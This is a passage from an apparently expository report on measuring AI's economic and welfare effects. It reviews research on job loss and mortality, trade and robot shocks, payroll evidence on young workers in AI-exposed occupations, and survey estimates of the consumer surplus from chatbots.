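The estimated loss depended on the comparison. Earnings began to fall three years before the layoff, so using the final year before it as the baseline would have roughly halved the estimate. Comparing the workers with colleagues who kept their jobs at the same firm reduces it by a fifth, because those colleagues' pay fell behind too. Either method would understate the earnings workers lose in AI layoffs.

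Employment statistics would have missed most of the damage. After the first year, the laid-off workers had jobs almost as often as expected, partly because the study left out anyone who earned nothing for a full calendar year. In *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.3 million people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years. Of these, 66.1 percent had work again by January 2026. That figure would include someone rehired at three quarters of their former pay.

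Workers' losses also vary widely around the average. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, studied firm closures in West Germany between 2000 and 2005 and found that a minority of workers with catastrophic losses accounted for much of the average loss. The median would hide this harm because the person in the middle is not among those who lost most, whereas in the invented economy of 100 adults the median revealed a loss that the average hid.

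In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched the Pennsylvania records to Social Security death records up to 2006. They studied only men, because too few women had held such stable jobs in the 1970s. The men's death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after a layoff, and still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later. If that gap lasted for life, a man laid off at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life. Men laid off close to retirement age showed little effect.

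| Years | Deaths per 1,000 laid-off men a year | Deaths per 1,000 other men a year | Extra deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–93 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 1994–99 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 2000–06 | 11.9 | 10.3 | 1.6 |

These are raw rates, not adjusted for differences between the groups. The relative gap shrank from 40 percent to 16 percent as the men aged and deaths became common in both groups, but the number of extra deaths did not fall. Whether the harm faded therefore depends on which of these measures is used. The 2000–06 gap alone could be due to chance, so the evidence for lasting harm comes from the regressions, which pool all the years.

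Firms may lay off their sickest workers first. To check whether this explained their results, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone who had worked at a shrinking firm, including the people it kept, with workers at stable firms. A firm's choice of whom to dismiss cannot affect that comparison, which gave similar results.

Evidence from Europe is more mixed. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Swedish study that found extra deaths for up to four years after a closure and a Finnish study that found none. They note that European workers often have universal health insurance and lose less pay. But a Dutch study, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, found that sudden closures raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points.

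Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that the average worker lost about $200,000 in lifetime earnings. They value the 1.5 years of lost life at about $100,000, assuming a whole life is worth $5 million. An income measure could miss up to a third of the combined loss. The share is smaller if workers died earlier because they had less to spend on their health, since adding the two losses would then count some of the harm twice. They think most of the $100,000 should still be added, because Americans pay only a small part of their health costs themselves.

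### Imports from China and cheaper goods

Trade with China raised American incomes slightly overall but eliminated a large share of factory jobs in some areas. China's exports surged after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared American commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labour market) by how directly their industries competed with Chinese imports. From 2000 to 2019, this competition lowered the share of people with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, 55 percent of the total decline in that share.

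The growth in imports levelled off in 2010. According to *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, employment in the exposed areas had still not recovered nine years later, and most of the lost factory jobs had not been replaced by other work. Marriage rates fell, and more children lived in poverty.

Consumers gained from cheaper goods. Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* describes the overall benefit to the US economy as positive but small. SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a Stanford research brief, reports that 6.3 percent of the population (some 20 million people) lost real income even after accounting for lower prices. The change was a modest success by national income, and a success for more than nine people in ten by a count of winners and losers. The 6.3 percent probably undercounts the losers, because the underlying study compares average incomes in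 whole commuting zones and so misses, for example, a machinist who was laid off in a zone that gained on average.

Local averages can also recover even when the people who were harmed do not. In Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson report that exposed areas added jobs outside manufacturing. Younger workers, many of them immigrants, took those jobs, while the original factory workers mostly stayed in a shrinking industry. These areas would appear to have adjusted if judged by their employment rates.

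### Deaths in areas that lost factories

Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, tested whether the same shock raised death rates, using a change in American trade policy that exposed some counties to import competition much more than others. They studied "deaths of despair" (deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide) and found that fatal overdoses rose in the more exposed counties, specifically among white people. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, moving a county from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure added 2 to 3 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year, when the average county had 5. That is an increase of about half in overdose deaths, but only about 0.3 percent in deaths from all causes, at a typical rate of 880 per 100,000.

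The result also depends on which causes of death are counted. An earlier version, Pierce and Schott's *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (2016), reported more suicides but fewer fatal heart attacks in exposed counties. *Is Trade with China a Factor in Rising Mortality*, a critique from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pointed out that suicides rose by 0.42 per 100,000 while heart attack deaths fell by 2.69, and that the paper gave no result for deaths from all causes combined. It also objected that healthy and employable people may have moved away, which would raise the death rate among those left behind without harming anyone.

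Opioids also make the effect of trade hard to isolate, because overdoses were rising across the United States for reasons unrelated to trade. Pierce and Schott found that their results held after they allowed for state opioid laws and earlier trends in deaths. These checks help, but statistical controls cannot fully separate the two causes. If job loss led more people onto disability insurance and painkillers, controlling for local opioid use would make the estimate leave out some of the harm trade caused. If the drugs would have arrived anyway, omitting that control would attribute the resulting deaths to trade.

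In *Trading Goods for Lives*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026) count all deaths, so they don't have to choose which causes to include. They studied the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which gradually removed tariffs on Mexican goods from 1994, by comparing 722 commuting zones with different exposure to Mexican competition. Before 1994, death rates had moved in parallel in more and less exposed zones. Over the next 15 years, the age-adjusted death rate in a zone with average exposure was 0.68 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The increase grew gradually, along with the job losses. The result held when they controlled for Chinese imports and the opioid epidemic, and they found no sign that unusual numbers of people had left the exposed areas.

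The death rate rose most among men who were 25 to 44 in 1994, by 8.9 percent in the most exposed quarter of zones relative to the least exposed. But people over 65, mostly women, accounted for about half of the extra deaths, and few of them can have lost a job to Mexico. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that elderly widows lost financial help when their children were out of work, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. A study that followed only workers would have missed these deaths.

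An increase of 0.68 percent is too small to notice in any one town. In a population of 100,000 with 880 deaths a year, it adds six deaths, while chance alone typically changes the total by about 30 (√880). In a country of 270 million, the same increase would add about 16,000 deaths a year, if the local effects can be added up nationally. Death rates in the United States were falling for other reasons between 1994 and 2008, so comparing those two years would have shown only an improvement.

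Finkelstein and colleagues then weighed the deaths against what people gained from trade, using this approximation:

net effect ≈ consumption gain + change in life expectancy × (V/c + 1/(γ − 1))

V is the value of a year of life, c is a year's consumption, and γ measures how sharply the utility curve bends, like the Treasury's µ. The paper sets γ to 2, which makes the last term 1. An earlier study estimated the gain from higher real wages at 0.11 percent of consumption. For a 45-year-old man, the paper's results imply a fall in life expectancy of about 0.093 percent, equivalent to about 3 percent of such men losing one year each. If a year of life is worth two years' consumption, the net effect is 0.11 − 0.093 × (2 + 1) = −0.17 percent. If it is worth five, the net effect is −0.45 percent. By this formula, the gain outweighs the deaths only if a year of life is worth less than about a fifth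 of a year's consumption.

The calculation depends on the 0.11 being roughly right and complete. *NAFTA and Mortality* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog, objects that the paper's title refers to the effects of NAFTA, while its data cover only competition from Mexican imports. The agreement also opened export markets and lowered prices. Finkelstein and colleagues accept that a comparison between zones cannot detect effects that were the same in all zones, including any lives saved by higher national income. They describe the calculation as an illustration.

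### Industrial robots

Robots are a closer comparison to AI than imports are, because they replace workers directly. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) estimated how automation changed US death rates by age and sex. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, the study found that the spread of factory robots between 1993 and 2007 raised deaths from all causes among men and women aged 45 to 54, including deaths from overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease.

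*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) found that when an area's exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation, 1.2 fewer workers in every 100 were injured each year. But the areas with more robots also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems. Robots therefore look beneficial when judged by injury rates and harmful when judged by death rates, partly because injury rates cover only people who still have jobs.

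In the Sciencenews.dk interview *Automation is harmful to the mental health of its human co-workers*, Rania Gihleb put the increase at 37.8 drug or alcohol deaths per 100,000 people, more than seven times the average county's overdose rate in 2000. That figure is hard to believe even with alcohol deaths included, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

Gihleb and colleagues found no such increase in Germany. The working-paper version of *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* reports that robots made jobs there about 4 percent less physically intense. Gihleb and colleagues explain that robots did not cause disruptive job losses in Germany, and that labour-market institutions determine how much robots harm mental health. Germany also had no opioid epidemic on the American scale, so comparing the two countries cannot show which difference mattered. Either way,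 if deaths rose after a country adopted AI, the rise would partly reflect conditions in that country.

### Why death rates fall in recessions

Death rates have often fallen during recessions, although Miller, the OpenResearch economist, assumed that recessions cannot be good for people. In 2000 the economist Christopher Ruhm reported that deaths in American states fell when unemployment rose. Later research found the same pattern in Canada and several European countries, but the link weakened in the United States in the years before 2007.

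In *Lives Versus Livelihoods* (2025), Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues estimated how the Great Recession of 2007–09 affected death rates by comparing harder-hit commuting zones with less affected ones. Each one-point rise in an area's unemployment rate lowered its age-adjusted death rate by 0.5 percent. National unemployment rose by 4.6 points, which implies a 2.3 percent fall in the death rate, lasting at least ten years. They estimate that one in 25 55-year-olds gained a year of life. Only 27 percent of the more than 300 experts they surveyed beforehand had predicted that deaths would fall.

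About three quarters of the avoided deaths were among people over 65, who had lost little or no income. The researchers therefore looked for a cause that could affect people outside the labour market, and identified air pollution. Pollution fell where the economy shrank, and this may account for between a fifth and all of the decline in deaths. The researchers found little evidence that people with more free time had looked after themselves better.

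Sullivan and von Wachter had already argued that their findings were compatible with Ruhm's, because long-serving workers who lose their jobs are a small share of the people a recession affects. Their figures support this. In an area of 100,000 people with 880 deaths a year, a recession that lowers deaths by 2.3 percent means 20 fewer deaths. If 2,000 men there lose long-held jobs and die at the raw Pennsylvania rates for 1987–93, an extra 1.5 per 1,000, that adds three deaths. The net fall of 20 then consists of three more deaths among the laid-off men and 23 fewer among everyone else.

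This arithmetic doesn't explain why total deaths rose where trade destroyed jobs. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi compared four kinds of employment decline and found that the effect on deaths varied with the share of lost jobs that were in manufacturing.

| Source of the job losses | Share in manufacturing | Change in death rate per one-point fall in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Competition from China | Over 90% | +1.5% |
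| Competition from Mexico after NAFTA | Over 80% | +1.4% |
| Ordinary yearly changes, 1986–2008 | 33% | −0.35% |
| Great Recession | 15% | −0.75% |

The estimate for China is the least secure of the four because its margin of error only just excludes zero. But the pattern also appears within the Great Recession. Losing one percentage point of employment in manufacturing raised the death rate by 1.4 percent, while losing a point in other sectors lowered it by 1.1 percent. If m is the share of lost jobs that were in manufacturing, the combined effect is 1.4m − 1.1(1 − m), so a downturn would raise the death rate if m were above about 0.44.

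Nobody knows why factory job losses raised death rates while losses in other sectors lowered them. The pattern held whether the jobs had belonged to prime-age men or to other people, which counts against the simplest explanation, that factories employ many prime-age men, whose health suffers most when they lose work. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that factory jobs, which pay more and are more often unionised, may be unusually good compared with what their former holders can find next. But in the Pennsylvania evidence, men laid off outside manufacturing lost about as much pay as those laid off from factories, and the long-run rise in their death rate was not measurably different. The gap between sectors may therefore owe more to what happens to laid-off workers' neighbours than to the workers themselves.

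In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, about 8 percent fewer people have jobs by 2030, and the losses fall on office work. If 60 percent of adults would otherwise be employed, the share working outside manufacturing falls by nearly five percentage points. Applied mechanically, the 1.1 percent fall in the death rate for each point of lost employment implies that the death rate would drop by about 5 percent. A government that used mortality as its measure could then conclude that mass unemployment among office workers had benefited the public.

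The forecast is probably wrong, because the fall in deaths during recessions seems to come largely from lower output, which makes the air cleaner. In the extreme scenario output rises instead, so an area could have the layoffs without the cleaner air. Mortality might still fall if AI improved medicine, and that would be a real benefit, but most of the people who gained would be elderly, unlike most of those who lost their jobs.

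Linking death records to earnings records, as in Pennsylvania, separates these groups, but it takes a long time. Sullivan and von Wachter published their results more than twenty years after the layoffs, and Finkelstein and colleagues published theirs 32 years after NAFTA took effect. The payroll data on AI and jobs cover only a few years. They can show who has lost work or pay long before anyone knows whether the loss shortened their lives.

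## Payroll data and AI's effect on jobs

Payroll records can reveal a change in hiring within weeks. Economists have searched them for signs of AI's effect on jobs since 2025 and disagree about the results. Some of the disagreement is about causes, because interest rates, the pandemic and remote work also changed hiring in the same years. The rest comes from the studies measuring different outcomes.

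### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. It follows a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. The study first appeared in August 2025 and has been updated since.

ADP assigns job titles to occupations, and the researchers give each occupation a score for exposure to AI. The score reflects how many of the occupation's tasks people could do at least twice as fast with a language model's help. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by score and track employment in each group by age. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are among the least exposed.

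Across all ages, the researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15 percent with data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

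The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. A study like the Pennsylvania one, which followed people who had lost long-held jobs, would not measure this harm.

A decline in employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI would also be hard to see in overall employment figures. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample in November 2022, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), and about 57 percent of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 percent fall in those groups over three and a half years removes about 0.5 percent of all jobs (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11).

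The 19 percent can also overstate how much work young people have lost. Suppose 100 young people would normally hold exposed jobs and 100 would hold other jobs, but ten of the first group take other jobs instead. Exposed employment falls to 90 and other employment rises to 110. Exposed employment is then 18 percent lower than other employment (1 − 90/110), although nobody is out of work. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 ended 1.9 percent below its November 2022 level. Employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent, so young workers fell behind older ones, but by much less than 19 percent.

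The first versions of the study used a regression to compare employment in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm and month. This removed the effect of shocks that hit every job at a firm alike, such as a lost contract. The estimated relative decline was 13 percent with data to July 2025 and 16 percent with data to September. In 2026 the researchers improved the way they match job titles to exposure scores. The within-firm estimates were still negative, but they now varied with the details of the regression, and the researchers switched their headline measure to the simple gap. They disclosed the change and recalculated the older figure, but they made the change after seeing the results, and the simple gap does not control for shocks to particular firms.

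The within-firm comparison can miss part of AI's effect on jobs. If a call-centre company loses clients to a chatbot and shrinks every department, the regression counts the decline shared by all departments as a shock to that firm.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Two things besides AI could each explain why young programmers found fewer openings. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. To test these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed fifth, using firms in ADP's payroll records since 2018.

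| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, Nov 2022 to June 2026 (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, since the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, are mostly jobs with low AI exposure. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

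Over-hiring by technology firms cannot explain the gap either, because the gap hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations or technology firms. But exposed jobs of all kinds did well during the pandemic. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The fall had erased the pandemic gain by November 2022 and then continued for more than three years, to about 17 points below the earlier level.

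Even so, AI probably did not cause all of the decline after that date. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study monthly, reports that with the broadest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably drove the earlier part. The 19 percent figure is measured from November 2022, so it includes those earlier losses.

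Education is the hardest factor to handle, because adjusting for it halves the estimate and there are good arguments for and against doing so. The dilemma resembles the one over opioids in the research on Chinese imports. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, adjusting for degrees removes some of AI's effect. If disrupted schooling during the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, an estimate without the adjustment attributes some of the pandemic's effect to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment, 9 and 18 points, as the two ends of a range.

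Two further patterns are more consistent with AI than with the other explanations. The researchers used records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to distinguish occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI from those where they work alongside it. Young people's employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in delegation, and the link was weaker at older ages. The decline among the most exposed young workers was also steepest, at about 19 percent, in the states where people used Claude most. Both patterns are correlations based on usage of one company's product.

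### Unemployment, Danish pay and the mix of occupations

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic chose unemployment as their main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and has not found one, whereas a fall in employment in one occupation may only mean that people moved to another. They set out their method before any large effect had appeared, hoping this would make later findings more reliable than an analysis designed after such effects had appeared.

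Massenkoff and McCrory also measured exposure differently. The score in the Stanford study's main results reflects what language models could do, while theirs counts a task only if people already use Claude for it at work. It gives full weight to tasks that people automate and half weight to tasks where Claude assists. Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered only 33 percent. By their measure, 30 percent of American workers have no exposure.

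Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI relative to workers with no exposure. They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point. But they found that people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that is barely statistically significant.

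Massenkoff and McCrory's results are compatible with Stanford's. Suppose exposed occupations hire 14 fewer young people than usual, of whom six take other jobs, five return to university and three keep looking. Employment in exposed occupations falls by 14, total employment falls by eight, and unemployment rises by three. Massenkoff and McCrory's analysis might miss even those three, because the survey they use lists no occupation for people who have never had a job.

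*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a survey to identify which Danish workers and employers had adopted AI, instead of inferring adoption from people's occupations. The survey, conducted in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including software developers, teachers and office clerks. The study links their answers to official records of each person's pay and hours, and compares chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, chatbot use had not changed earnings or hours by more than 2 percent. The study also found no effect among daily users or people who reported large productivity gains.

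Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut young workers' jobs no more than workplaces that did not. This is the strongest evidence against the view that AI has caused the decline, although it cannot rule out effects that also reach workplaces that have not adopted AI. Employers may hold back on hiring because they expect AI to improve, even if they do not use it yet. Adopters may also take customers from other firms. For example, if two firms each employ 100 young people and one adopts AI and wins customers from the other, the second firm might cut its young staff to 80. The adopter then employs 20 more young people than its competitor, which makes adoption look good for employment, although the two firms together have lost 20 jobs. The Danish records also end in December 2024, and AI systems have improved considerably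 since then.

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale studied the whole workforce. Their summary for Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, reports that the mix of occupations was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the Budget Lab's 2026 tracking also found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment. This is good evidence against mass displacement, but it reveals little about young workers, whose losses amount to about 0.5 percent of jobs in the Stanford sample.

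*Graduating into Disruption*, a US Census Bureau working paper from September 2026, reports that employment was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower for graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. Part of the decline came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Number of employees aged 22–25 | More and less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall by June 2026 |
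| Anthropic | Unemployment rate | Most exposed workers and unexposed workers | No clear rise |
| Anthropic | Rate of starting jobs, ages 22–25 | Same groups of occupations | 14% lower than in 2022 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Earnings and hours | Chatbot users and non-users | Effects above 2% ruled out |
| Budget Lab at Yale | Mix of occupations | Whole workforce over time | Broadly stable |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | Employment and earnings of new graduates | Degree subjects by exposure | 5 points and 13% lower |

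Brookings' review *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That is a fair judgement about whether AI is the cause. But the narrower claim that young people have found it harder to get into occupations exposed to AI now has support from payroll records, Danish registers, a household survey and the Census Bureau.

### What official statistics can detect

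The main US source for monthly unemployment figures is the Current Population Survey, which questions a sample of households. It works well for the whole country but poorly for small groups. Suppose 300 of the people who answer in a given month are young and work in jobs exposed to AI. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 17 (√300), and the difference between two months would have a margin of error of about 16 percent, so the survey could not reliably distinguish an 11 percent fall from chance. Pooling many months reduces the error but delays the result.

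The American Community Survey is much larger, but its results come out once a year. In its 2022 to 2024 data, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers is 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points). They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where exposed jobs grew faster in the official survey. Some of that difference may arise because the Census Bureau changed its immigration estimates and reweighted the 2024 survey to match. But ADP's clients are also larger than the typical firm, so if young people found jobs at small or new firms instead, the payroll sample would show a loss that did not occur in the wider economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore warn against applying their figure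 to the whole country.

Administrative records avoid sampling noise, but the American ones are incomplete. In a study summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found that early-career hiring in AI-exposed industries fell straight after ChatGPT's release, though some of these trends may have begun earlier. The study used hiring records that group workers by age and industry but not occupation, so they do not separate a hospital's programmers from its nurses.

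California publishes a tracker based on unemployment insurance claims, the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the same team, in related work, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Claims data are well suited to measuring layoffs, but they reveal little about slower hiring because graduates who have never had a job generally cannot claim.

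Danish tax authorities have collected the earnings, hours, occupation and industry for every job each month since 2008, and Statistics Denmark can survey the same people and link their answers. The United States has no equivalent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a similar dataset as the American ideal, with frequent records of all employment that include age and occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own AI exposure categories in August 2026, but collecting occupation codes with payroll taxes would probably do more to settle the dispute over AI and jobs than another exposure score.

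### The Stanford AI Economic Indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, launched a public platform called the AI Economic Indicators on 10 June 2026, with three dashboards (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). One updates the payroll study every month. Another, the Adoption Monitor, collects surveys on who uses AI. The surveys already conflict on use at work, which has fallen in one series but is still rising towards 50 percent in two others.

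The third dashboard, the Transformation Tracker, looks for signs that AI is speeding up economic growth. The lab originally called it the Takeoff Tracker. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the tracker grew out of a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who proposed six tests for whether computers were about to make growth accelerate sharply. Its twelve measures include three of those tests, along with others such as interest rates and electricity generation.

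For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates the values likely if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A current value at or above the 95th percentile of those simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th counts as mild evidence. On 1 July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral, including growth in output and productivity. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

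If nothing had changed since 2010, chance would put about 2.4 of the twelve indicators at mild or above and 0.6 at strong. The actual counts are six and two, though several of the indicators overlap. The two strong ones are the share of income that goes to capital, and software and research as a share of business assets. Both have been rising since long before ChatGPT. The lab deliberately flattens the trend so that a continued rise counts as evidence, which means that a trend with older causes can earn the strongest rating.

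Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* measures the size of a transformation, not whether people benefit from it. Its five core questions include consumer surplus, the difference between what a good is worth to its users and what they pay, but none of the launch dashboards measured it. The tracker's closest measure of how ordinary people are faring is capital's share of income, which rises as labour's share falls.

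### What a count of jobs leaves out

Employment can fall because people want to work less, as many OpenResearch recipients apparently did, or because nobody will hire them. A simple way to tell the difference is to ask people whether they want more work. The broadest US unemployment rate partly captures this by including part-time workers who cannot find full-time jobs and people who want work but have recently stopped looking. However, it still counts a trained programmer who stocks shelves full-time as fully employed.

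Pay data can reveal losses that employment figures miss, as the Census Bureau's paper on graduates illustrates. In an invented example that matches both of the paper's headline numbers, 90 of every 100 graduates would normally find work at an average of $60,000, but only 85 now do, at $55,000. Employment falls by 5 percentage points, while average earnings across all 100 fall from $54,000 to $46,750, or 13 percent. More than half of that loss in earnings comes from lower pay among graduates who found a job.

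Average wages can also rise when nobody gets a raise. If a firm employs ten juniors at $50,000 and ten seniors at $100,000, the average is $75,000. If all the juniors leave and the firm replaces only five of them, the average rises to about $83,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at new hires and at people who stayed with the same firm. They found that starting pay for young workers had no clear link to exposure, and that pay for those who stayed had grown slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Their figures cover only base salary, so they would not show cuts to bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up more of the pay in highly exposed jobs.

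Job security and the content of the work are harder to measure. Hiring and departures have both slowed in the American labour market since 2022. Fewer departures could mean that people are safer in their jobs, or that they can no longer leave bad ones, as in the invented economy of 100 adults. Employment, pay and hours could be the same in either case. Counting resignations and layoffs separately would help distinguish the two, as would asking people whether they could find a comparable job.

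In Denmark, work changed but pay and hours did not. Where employers encouraged chatbots, users reported saving more time and being more satisfied with their jobs, and 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. About 17 percent of users in workplaces with active AI initiatives had new tasks, such as checking AI output. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. These changes may have improved users' working lives or just given them more to do for the same pay. We can't tell which from earnings data, and the people who answered the survey's satisfaction questions had chosen to use the tools.

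The labour share adds information about who receives the gains, and governments already publish it. But it is a ratio, so it can fall while workers get richer or rise while they get poorer. If output grows by 30 percent and total pay by 10 percent, a labour share of 60 percent drops to 60 × 1.10 / 1.30, or about 51 percent. If output instead shrinks by 5 percent in a recession and pay by 3 percent, the share rises to about 61 percent. The labour share is most useful alongside total labour income, which shows whether workers' pay rose or fell. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, for example, the share falls sharply while labour income barely changes.

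Those two figures still don't account for the capital income that workers receive from shares they own, often through a pension fund. They also don't count what people gain from using AI outside work, often for free.

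## What chatbot users would pay and how they feel

A free chatbot adds almost nothing to GDP, however useful people find it. Economists have tried to measure this missing value by asking users how much they would have to be paid to give the chatbot up. Psychologists have asked chatbot users how they feel, and one set of answers can suggest that users benefit while the other suggests that they are harmed.

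### The price of a month without AI

GDP adds up goods and services at the prices people pay. A $20 monthly subscription adds $20 a month whether the subscriber would have cancelled at $21 or kept paying at $200. A free account adds nothing apart from any advertising. Suppose someone who used to pay an adviser $150 for help with a tax return gets equally good help from a free chatbot and spends the $150 on a weekend away. GDP stays the same, even though this person now gets a weekend away as well as the tax help.

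The missing amount is consumer surplus. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) proposed estimating it by offering large numbers of people a simple choice. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to AI by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT or Claude, for one month starting the next morning in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500, and answered yes or no. The question was about giving up the tools because respondents already had them. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so a question about paying would have produced a lower figure.

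One yes or no says little about a person's price, but the share of refusals at each sum traces a demand curve for the whole group. In one round of the survey, according to Collis, 56 percent of users turned down $1, 28 percent turned down $55 and 12 percent turned down $400. The area under the curve is the average payment demanded, and the national figure follows from it:

consumer surplus per year = average monthly payment × number of users × 12

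| | 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adult users (millions) | 82.3 | 98.8 | 115.3 |
| Average payment demanded per month | $98 | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment demanded per month | $0.52 | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Consumer surplus per year | $97 billion | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last two columns come from samples of 1,491 and 1,908 people, chosen to match the American population by age, gender and ethnicity. Collis and Brynjolfsson published the 2024 total in an August 2025 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). They compared it with about $7 billion in US revenue for the companies selling the tools. The 2024 total is the least reliable of the three. Its $98 per user is the same as the July 2025 figure, while the $0.52 median comes from a small survey in December 2024, so the calculation may have applied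 a later valuation to earlier users.

Of the $56 billion rise between July 2025 and March 2026, about $31 billion came from existing users valuing the tools more, $19 billion from new users counted at the old value per user, and $5 billion from those new users valuing the tools above that level. Nguyen's latest estimate, in *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. All of the growth since March came from new users, and the value per user fell slightly.

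These totals depend heavily on the 12 percent of users who refused even $500 to go without AI for a month, which half of users would do for about $11. The calculation caps everyone at $500, so those who refused contribute about $60 (0.12 × $500) to the average of $124.50. If their true price were $1,000, the average would be about $185 and the annual total $255 billion. If they were rejecting the question on principle and valued AI as much as other users do, the average would be about $73 and the total about $100 billion.

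The AI survey was also hypothetical, so respondents did not have to go through with their choices. In the experiments that established the method, as Brynjolfsson (2025) describes them, participants risked losing the service they were pricing, which gave them a reason to answer carefully. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any bias from hypothetical choices is probably similar in each round, so the estimated growth is more trustworthy than the estimated level.

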